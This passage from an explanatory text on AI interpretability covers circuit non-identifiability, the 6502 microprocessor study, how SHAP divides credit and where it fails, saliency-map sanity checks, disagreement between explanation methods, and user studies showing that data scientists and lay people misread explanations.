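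### Many explanations for one network

Unlimited computing power would remove all the obstacles described so far, but a network could still have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them, the XOR network with six hidden neurons described earlier, has 85 working circuits. Counting the possible ways to read these circuits as logic gates gives about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading. Many of these contradict each other about what a given neuron computes.

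Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where the activations followed each algorithm's steps. Again, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

Choosing the smallest circuit requires a definition of "smallest", and there are several. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six parts and two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Part v1 copies x2. Parts v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute the XOR of x1 and x2 (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts equal 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x2.

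| Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| The circuit fails if it loses one particular part | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| The circuit fails if it loses any single part | v1, v2, v3 |
| No smaller selection of the circuit's parts works | v2, v4 |
| No smaller circuit works anywhere in the network | v1 |

The last two circuits share no parts. One copies x2, while the other recovers it by combining x1 with the XOR. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 give the right output for every input, so testing more inputs could never tell those 16 apart.

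Intervening on the network doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network changes its output for some inputs, even though v1 alone would be enough. Part of the disagreement disappears once people say whether they are asking what is sufficient (v1) or what could break the network (all five).

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict and change a network's behaviour can accept any explanation that works. But people who want the one algorithm the network really uses will need stricter criteria, perhaps several kinds of evidence that must all agree. Nobody has shown that such criteria would leave exactly one explanation. The counts of working explanations also come from tiny networks trained on logic functions, where the algorithms differ in only a few steps. A larger task might rule out more explanations, but it also allows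 many more, and nobody can list them all to check.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Interpretability researchers can record everything in a network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether having that much data is enough to reveal how a system works, using a machine that people already understood. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all its connections. The simulation showed the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

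Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that the games use differently, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong.

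Next, they looked for transistors whose activity followed something visible on the screen. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five they present had a direct role in setting that brightness. Interpretability researchers risk a similar mistake when they name a neuron after the inputs that activate it.

Other methods did somewhat better. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another, which infers influence from timing, correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But in the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of the methods revealed the sequence engineering students learn, in which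 such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

The researchers failed even though they had the data they needed and textbooks contain a short description of the chip. They lacked a method for getting from the data to that description. Jonas and Kording caution that chips differ from brains. Chips also differ from neural networks, but the 6502 should have been easier to analyse than a trained network because engineers designed it in modules with definite functions.

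The choice of behaviour also mattered, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers use contrasting inputs for the same purpose, to isolate one function.

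## How data scientists use and misread explanation tools

When data scientists want to know why a model turned down a loan applicant, they usually run a ready-made program that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Few of them trace circuits or search for sufficient reasons. Researchers call this scoring feature attribution, because data scientists call a model's inputs its features. These features are columns in a table, such as age or income, and are different from the internal features that sparse autoencoders look for.

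The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented it as a common framework for several earlier methods.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the change they make to the output.

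Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. It outputs 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both, so the two inputs together raise the output by 50. If we add A first, A raises the output by 20 and B then raises it by another 30. If we add B first, B raises it by 10 and A then raises it by another 40. SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders, so it attributes (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 to A and (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 to B.

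For n inputs, the formula is:

credit of input i = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S, and s is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs in total, this share is always one half.

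Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of methods, only these scores have all three of the following desirable properties: the scores add up to the total change in the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input adds more to the output in every combination of inputs.

These properties do not make the scores easy to interpret. In the example, A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The extra 20 is an interaction, which appears only when both inputs are present. SHAP gives half of it to each. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use the general version of this rule, in which SHAP divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved. The final scores contain no sign of the division, so very different models can get the same ones:

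| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs reinforce each other | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| The inputs act separately | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| The inputs partly duplicate each other | 10 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Supplying only A would raise the output by 20 in the first model and by 40 in the third, but the scores are identical.

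The XOR network is a more extreme case, because each input can raise or lower the output by 1, depending on the other. If 0 stands for a missing input, these effects cancel on (1, 1), and both inputs get a score of 0, as if neither mattered.

An extension called Faith-SHAP gives interactions their own scores. In the first model above, it would give 20 to A, 10 to B and 20 to the pair. Enouen and Liu point out that a version limited to pairs still does not separately score any interaction among three or more inputs.

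### What the program puts in place of a missing input

Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so SHAP has to fill the gap. It can use a fixed value, such as zero. It can also average the model's output over values drawn at random from the data, or only over values that are likely given the remaining inputs.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes drawbacks of all three. Fixed and random values can both create unrealistic cases. A random age, for example, might make a retired surgeon 17 years old. Restricting the values to likely ones avoids this but takes more computing, and it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only a person's years of education, but the table also lists their highest degree, which always matches the years. The degree gets no credit with random values, but it gets half with likely values because knowing the degree is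 as good as knowing the years.

The choice changes the scores for the XOR network too. If we average over the four possible input pairs instead of using zeros, each input gets a score of −0.25 on (1, 1) instead of 0. Both scores are correct, but a person who does not know which option the program used cannot tell what the score means.

The exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of inputs. There are 2^n sets for n inputs, so 7 inputs have 128 sets and 20 have more than a million. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) considers the calculation infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no general shortcut.

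Programs therefore estimate the scores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms for doing this. Some use the structure of one kind of model, such as decision trees, while others work with any model. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs the model on a sample of the sets and looks for the scores whose sums best match the outputs. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee's approximations for arbitrary models assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Neural networks are not linear, and their inputs may be related, as age and years of work experience are.

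Enouen and Liu suggest that data scientists compare the network with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and so has no interactions between inputs. If this model predicts as well as the network, SHAP scores are probably a fair summary. If it does much worse, the network may rely on interactions that the scores don't show.

In one test, a neural network predicted which kind of tree covers a plot of land and was right 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an additive model. An additive model that also allowed a few interactions reached 82.2 percent, so a data scientist could use that readable model instead of the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the network was right 65.0 percent of the time, but a model that added up separate contributions from small patches of the image was right only 33.2 percent of the time. Enouen and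 Liu take this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies image networks, although they allow that better training might narrow the gap.

### Faults that the charts could have revealed

A data scientist who knew all this could still use SHAP sensibly, as a first look at a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use it in practice. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work, and listed six common problems. They then built these problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

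Eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company explored a dataset and a model while researchers watched. Five had SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees, and six had charts of a generalised additive model. Neither model was a neural network, but SHAP produces the same kinds of chart for neural networks.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
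|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | a question asked if the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | education appeared twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | weekly hours came in four groups, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
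| Too little evidence | a question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The researchers counted even a sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. The problem that most people noticed was the one that the question itself raised. The false ages produced a clear spike at 38 in the charts, but seven of the eleven participants did not question it. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

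Some participants trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to the charts. One reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. But another participant became suspicious after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

Eleven people are too few to measure how common such mistakes are, so the researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. The charts showed scores on an axis labelled "Score" or "Shap value", and participants had to say what the scores represented. Only 5.6 percent did so accurately for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9 percent for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

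About half of the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to put the model into use. One of them worked out a story from the scrambled SHAP charts about education, marriage and race that "makes actual sense". Across the whole survey, only 18.3 percent of participants rated the model as not ready for use, and 14.2 percent were neutral.

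People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. Those who had the additive model's charts read them more accurately than those who had SHAP's, and reported less mental effort. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from SHAP itself, or from how its charts present the scores.

### Quick answers from ready-made charts

The survey compared tools only with one another. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared having a tool with having none, in an experiment with 119 practitioners. The researchers expected the tools to encourage what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, the tendency of people with limited time and attention to stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

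Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. Most had one of four explanation tools. The control group had an ordinary model with some hints and links, and had to produce most of the charts themselves.

| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
| Charts of an additive model | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
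| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have been right 40 percent of the time. People with a tool did barely better. They found interactive tools harder work than plain charts and were no more accurate with them, although the researchers had hoped that interactivity would make people explore more.

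The wrong answers only partly fit the theory. Each question had three wrong options. One was plausible because of how the charts looked, another because of common beliefs about income, and the third had no such appeal. As the theory predicts, people with the additive model's charts chose the plausible wrong options more often than the control group did, 46 percent of the time compared with 35. For people with SHAP charts, the figure was 38 percent, hardly more than for the control group. They chose the third option much more often than the control group did, 19 percent of the time compared with 6, so some of them may not have understood the charts.

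The experiment also put the tools at a disadvantage, because some of the wrong options were designed to mislead people who only glanced at a chart. Participants received a $25 gift card regardless of their score, so they had little reason to work slowly. The control group worked slowly anyway, and its members were more likely to read documentation and write their own code. That effort probably explains why they did better, since the charts contained useful information. Across all groups, people who were less confident in their answers tended to score higher.

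### Experts and novices with SHAP

More training might help, but the evidence on experience is mixed. The 2020 survey linked experience to more accurate reading. In the 2024 experiment, experience made people slightly less likely to choose the answer that only looked right on the chart, but it had no clear effect on how often they settled for a good-enough answer.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Each participant studied a table of Titanic passengers, using SHAP to see how a model predicted who had survived, and talked through their reasoning as they worked. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices got 80.9 percent right and experts 74.2 percent. Both groups were similarly confident, at about 6 out of 7.

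Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to different ways of working rather than to ability. The novices spent longer reading the SHAP tutorial, examined every chart closely and went back to them before answering. The experts started with their own ideas about the data, looked at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many preferred to write their own code, partly because they could not find out how SHAP calculated its scores; one wondered whether a score of −0.86 was a slope.

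Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth about the data, and few checked them another way. Several experts saw signs of faults in the data or the model but blamed SHAP for them, so they trusted it less even though these signs were useful. Only two experts correctly attributed the faults to the data or the model.

The difference in scores is weak evidence that novices do better. It is less than one question out of ten, and scores varied widely within both groups. If experts and novices were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time. The questions also tested how well people could read the model's outputs, which favours those who had studied the charts closely. Most participants, who were all between 21 and 30, had graduate degrees, so the novices were not complete beginners.

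Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble recruiting suitable participants, a problem that may affect other studies too. They first chose people who had scored highly on an online test of AI knowledge, but found in interviews that most knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts.

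Harmanpreet Kaur worked on all three of these studies, and their tasks are similar. Replications by other groups, using neural networks and data that participants know from their own jobs, would show how far the results extend. The apartment-price experiments did have a similar result with lay people, who corrected a model's mistakes less when they could see its coefficients.

### Pictures that survive without the network

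Careful reading does not help if the explanation has little to do with the model. For image networks, many attribution methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. If the network classifies a photograph as a bird and the map shows a bird's outline, the explanation looks convincing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They made maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

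The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Its maps changed when the researchers randomised the network, and so did those of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, gave almost the same picture even after the researchers had randomised the whole network. Combining it with GradCAM did not solve the problem.

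Two other methods gave a less clear result. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as a blank image changes step by step into the real one, then multiplies by the size of the change. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the positive and negative scores soon had no relation to the original ones. But the outline of the bird was still visible, so someone looking at the map could easily have missed that the scores had changed.

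In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks could only memorise these labels, because nothing in an image predicted its label. For a handwritten zero, the map from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The researchers compared the misleading maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in any picture without a trained model. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient also helps to explain why shapes persist. The background pixels in these pictures of digits are 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient is. The background stays blank and the digit stands out, regardless of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the tests cannot help someone find faults in a model. For example, a doctor who saw a scan's outline highlighted would learn nothing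 about how the network had reached its diagnosis.

Later work supports part of this result and questions another part. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, passing the modified test as well as the plain gradient did.

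*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later adapted the tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image network designed to be easier to interpret, and the network's maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights. Passing is only a minimum requirement, however. A program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because new weights would produce new noise.

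### When methods disagree

Data scientists could protect themselves from a bad method by comparing several, but even sound methods can give different answers. Take the bank's formula from the previous section:

score = 4 × steady job + 3 × owns a home + 2 × old account − 3 × missed payment

Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment, so that input is 0, and suppose one applicant in three has missed one. Three common methods give three different scores for this input:

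| Method | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3 | a missed payment would lower the total by 3 |
| Gradient × input | −3 × 0 = 0 | this term adds nothing to the applicant's total |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | −3 × (0 − 1/3) = +1 | the clean record puts the applicant 1 point above average |

All three scores are correct, and the model is a sum of four terms. But a data scientist who sees only the scores might conclude that the payment record hurt the applicant, made no difference or helped.

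In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, all regular users of such methods, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists did not expect the exact numbers to match, but they cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

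The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both methods' top k ÷ k

If one method lists job, home and account as the top three features and another lists job, home and missed payment, their agreement is two-thirds. Stricter measures also require the same order or the same sign.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. On a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Kernel SHAP had only 128 sets of inputs to consider, so the researchers could calculate its scores exactly. Estimation errors in SHAP therefore cannot explain its disagreements with the other methods. Disagreement was greater on news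 articles, where every word is an input. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

Images produced both the strongest and the weakest agreement between methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions of each picture, and their rankings of those regions had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. On the tables of data, the methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about simple linear models.

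In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Others said SHAP and LIME are the usual choice for data in tables.

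Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is risky, because data scientists use explanations partly to find unexpected behavior in a model. If they always choose the explanation that looks right, they may reject the one that would have revealed a fault.

The same study asked how people resolve disagreements between explanations in their own work. Fourteen said they had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no way to decide, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners lack a principled way to choose. Fourteen answers are too few to show how common each approach is, but a principled choice would be difficult for anyone because, outside artificial tests, nobody has the true explanation to compare with.

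*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This would spare practitioners some confusing results, but methods can agree and still mislead. For the XOR network's input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the starting point, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each input a score of 0, although the answer depends on both inputs.

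## What users without training understand

A data scientist who doubts a chart can rerun the model, plot the data another way, or look up how the scores work. A loan applicant sees the questions on the form, the decision, and sometimes a short reason or a chart. A patient may see only a risk score, and a passenger in a self-driving car sees only that the car brakes.

Lay users often do not know the terms in explanations, such as "feature importance". They also have few ways to test a guess. The bank's formula from earlier has four yes-or-no inputs, so anyone who could run it freely would learn its answer for every combination in 16 trials. But an applicant gets one answer for one set of facts, and entering false facts to see what happens would be fraud. Lay users also tend not to notice what an explanation leaves out, and many of their mistakes come from filling the gaps themselves.

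Knowing the subject well does not make up for this. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, showed SHAP charts and other explanations to 39 people, including 13 mushroom experts. The model, a set of decision trees, told edible from poisonous mushrooms with 99.97 percent accuracy. Some experts skipped a chart and talked about mushroom biology instead, because they either could not read the chart or thought it was useless. All the experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and some argued that the charts did not help identify the species.

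### Learning to read an explanation by asking about it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether people understand explanations better if they can ask questions about them. The 60 participants came from fields such as business, linguistics and biology, and none had done research on explaining AI. They looked at five photographs that three image classifiers had all labelled the same way. Only the explanations differed. Each showed which parts of the picture had supposedly mattered. Participants had to use these explanations to choose the classifier that would do best on new pictures. The classifiers' accuracies were 84, 72 and 57 percent.

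One group then questioned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can discuss images. A second group talked to a version the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, and the third spent 15 minutes rereading the material. Everyone then repeated the task. The table shows how often they chose the best classifier. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Explanation method | Before, all groups | After rereading | After the ordinary chatbot | After the trained chatbot |
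|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

Each "after" figure comes from only five people, so the individual rows are imprecise, but the trained chatbot did best in all four. Rereading hardly helped. Integrated gradients maps, which score single pixels, initially led people to choose worse than chance.

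Explanations do not always show which classifier is more accurate, so Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers also had more sensible explanations. This made the task easier than it would be in real life. In some cases, people's trust also grew faster than their skill. Among those who discussed integrated gradients with the trained chatbot, trust in the method rose from 3.85 to 4.50 out of 7, but they still chose the wrong classifier more than half of the time.

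Of the 358 questions in the conversations, 87 were about basics, such as "What is a deep learning model?", 168 were about the explanation on the screen, and 103 went beyond it, for example to other methods or other pictures. Three annotators checked 30 of the trained chatbot's answers and judged about one in six to be factually wrong, and people who ask about basics will probably not notice these errors.

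### What passengers ask a self-driving car

People also need to know what to ask. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people short videos filmed through a windscreen and told them that the car drove itself, although human drivers had been at the wheel. After each video, participants could question the car, and a hidden researcher typed the answers.

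They asked more than 300 questions. About a quarter concerned the aftermath of a crash or near-crash, such as whether anyone was hurt and what the car would do next. Nearly as many were about what such cars can do in general and how they work. In the rest, people challenged the car's decisions, checked their own guesses about what had happened, or asked about the car's condition and surroundings.

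Even simple questions could be hard to answer well. One person asked, "Is the lighting good for you to see?" A yes or no would mislead, because self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor. Sunlight can disturb lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but it does not affect radar. Participants spoke to the car as if it were a single mind, so many of their questions involved several of its systems. Most explanation methods deal with one model at a time.

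In a second experiment, 83 people watched videos of crashes and near-crashes and took a quiz about each. Some saw only the videos. Others also got a written account of what the car had done and why, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that they could question, or both.

| What people had besides the video | Median score on the events | Median score on how self-driving cars work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7 | 64 |
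| Chatbot | 58.3 | 64 |
| Written account | 65.1 | 64 |
| Written account and chatbot | 65.1 | 68 |

The chatbot alone made no significant difference to how well people understood the events. Its answers about them were right 95 percent of the time, so wrong answers do not explain the result. But only 42 percent of the questions that group asked were about the event. The written accounts had an advantage because the researchers took both them and the quiz from the same expert notes. Even so, the result suggests that offering to answer questions is not enough when people do not know which questions would help.

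The higher score on how self-driving cars work was not quite statistically significant. The chatbot answered only about half to three fifths of such general questions correctly. Fewer than a quarter of participants knew how a car represents a stop sign or detects objects around it. Every participant wrongly said that self-driving cars cannot recognise a vehicle stopped ahead. They had just watched several crashes that they believed a self-driving car had caused, so they may have learned this from the experiment itself.

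### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can read an explanation correctly and still take too much from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a small neural network that used six facts about a person to score applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score:

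- SHAP scores, which divide the credit for the result among the six facts
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest changes that would have led to a better result
- curves that show how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same

The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked questions that an explanation could not answer, the participants rarely noticed that it couldn't. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answers on that.

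Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the counterfactual had mattered most. The bank's formula shows why this assumption can be wrong. An applicant with a home but no steady job or old account scores 3, one point short of a loan. "With an older account, you would have got the loan" is a correct counterfactual because the account would raise the score to 5, but the account has the smallest weight in the formula.

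Four people used SHAP scores to decide how a fact should change. One reasoned that three facts with negative SHAP scores must have been too low and needed to go up. This is a mistake, because a fact can also have a negative SHAP score when it is too high, as with the number of missed payments. All nine tried to judge importance from the shape of the curves, such as their steepness. In the bank's formula, a steady job changes an applicant's score more than anything else, but if every applicant has one, it cannot explain why their scores differ.

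The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen, so that every question could be answered from at least one of them. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best. One had judged feature importance from the curves and took the SHAP scores as confirmation when they happened to agree. A chatbot that gave the right explanation on request did not reliably help either, because it did not point out what was wrong with the participants' first interpretation.

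Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot that tells users what an explanation cannot show. If someone looking at the curves asks which fact mattered most, the chatbot explains why the curves cannot show this, then adds an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom said they knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP scores or curves and later answered ten questions without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

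| What people had | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP scores | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a short note | 29% | 16% |
| A chatbot that explained the limits | 50% | 34% |
| A chatbot that explained the limits and added another explanation | 66% | 61% |

After using the chatbots, people did better on the questions that had answers, whereas merely answering "cannot tell" more often would have made them do worse. With SHAP scores, they got 80 percent of these questions right after using the full chatbot, compared with 68 percent without one.

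The full chatbot did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. People who made the most mistakes in reading the explanations felt about as comfortable with them as people who made the fewest.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists knew of such misplaced confidence long before anyone studied it in AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower.

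People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that "How does this work?" has two meanings, so someone who can operate a device may think they know how its parts work. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks the question while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which buttons to press, and an answer about radio waves would not help. Another possible reason, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

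In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in AI explanations. They showed SHAP scores in a spreadsheet-like table to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none with a technical background. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), participants consistently rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. They also treated explanations of single predictions as if these described the whole model.

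The survey also reports the opposite mismatch in one study, where explanations that revealed a model's inner workings helped people do better on tests but did not make them feel that they understood the model better. A company that asks its customers whether an explanation was clear will therefore learn little about whether they understood it.

### Why numbers impress people

In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI react to explanations. Participants were asked to imagine being stranded on another planet, confined to a protective dome and dependent on food from a remote depot (VentureBeat, *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds*, 2021). They judged three robots. One gave a reason for each move, another only stated the move, and the third displayed the numbers that determined it.

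Both groups trusted the numbers more than they had reason to. People without an AI background often could not tell what the numbers meant and took this as a sign of intelligence. In *Explainable AI*, Lahaye (2024) quotes one of them, who wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

People with an AI background thought they could work with numbers. One said that they could do more with numbers if the robot failed, although nobody had explained what these numbers meant. Analytics India Magazine reports that this group trusted the numbers more than people without an AI background did, and seemed at greater risk of being misled by them.

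A number that people understand can also sway them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, most of them with advice from an AI system. People followed the advice more, and found the task less taxing, when the system stated high confidence. Following confident advice is sensible if the system is usually right when it is confident, but a user who sees eight cases has no good way to check that.

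### AI literacy among recruiters

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to understand AI systems and judge them critically. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) studied how AI literacy affects the use of explanations by 410 human resources managers in Germany. They showed the managers a screen, copied from a real product, from a program that ranks job applicants. The program had ranked one candidate first, with an A grade, although the next candidates matched the required skills better. The screen gave no reason for the ranking.

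Each manager then saw the same screen with one of three additions: "Important features" listed what had influenced the ranking, "What if?" gave counterfactuals, and "Ranking criteria" described the general criteria the model used. Before and after seeing the addition, the managers answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about the screen, such as that the second candidate had more suitable skills. The table gives the average number of right answers before and after, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes. Guessing would give about 1.7.

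| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only one of the nine combinations clearly improved people's understanding of the screen, and four significantly worsened it. Yet managers with medium or high literacy rated the screen more useful and trustworthy with every kind of addition. For example, they liked the ranking criteria, even though the criteria made them understand the screen less well.

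The one improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The highly literate managers who went on to see the important features had started with an unusually low score of 1.98, while the other two highly literate groups averaged about 2.4 after seeing the same screen. Measured from 2.4, the gain would be about 1 right answer instead of 1.4, which is still the largest change in the study.

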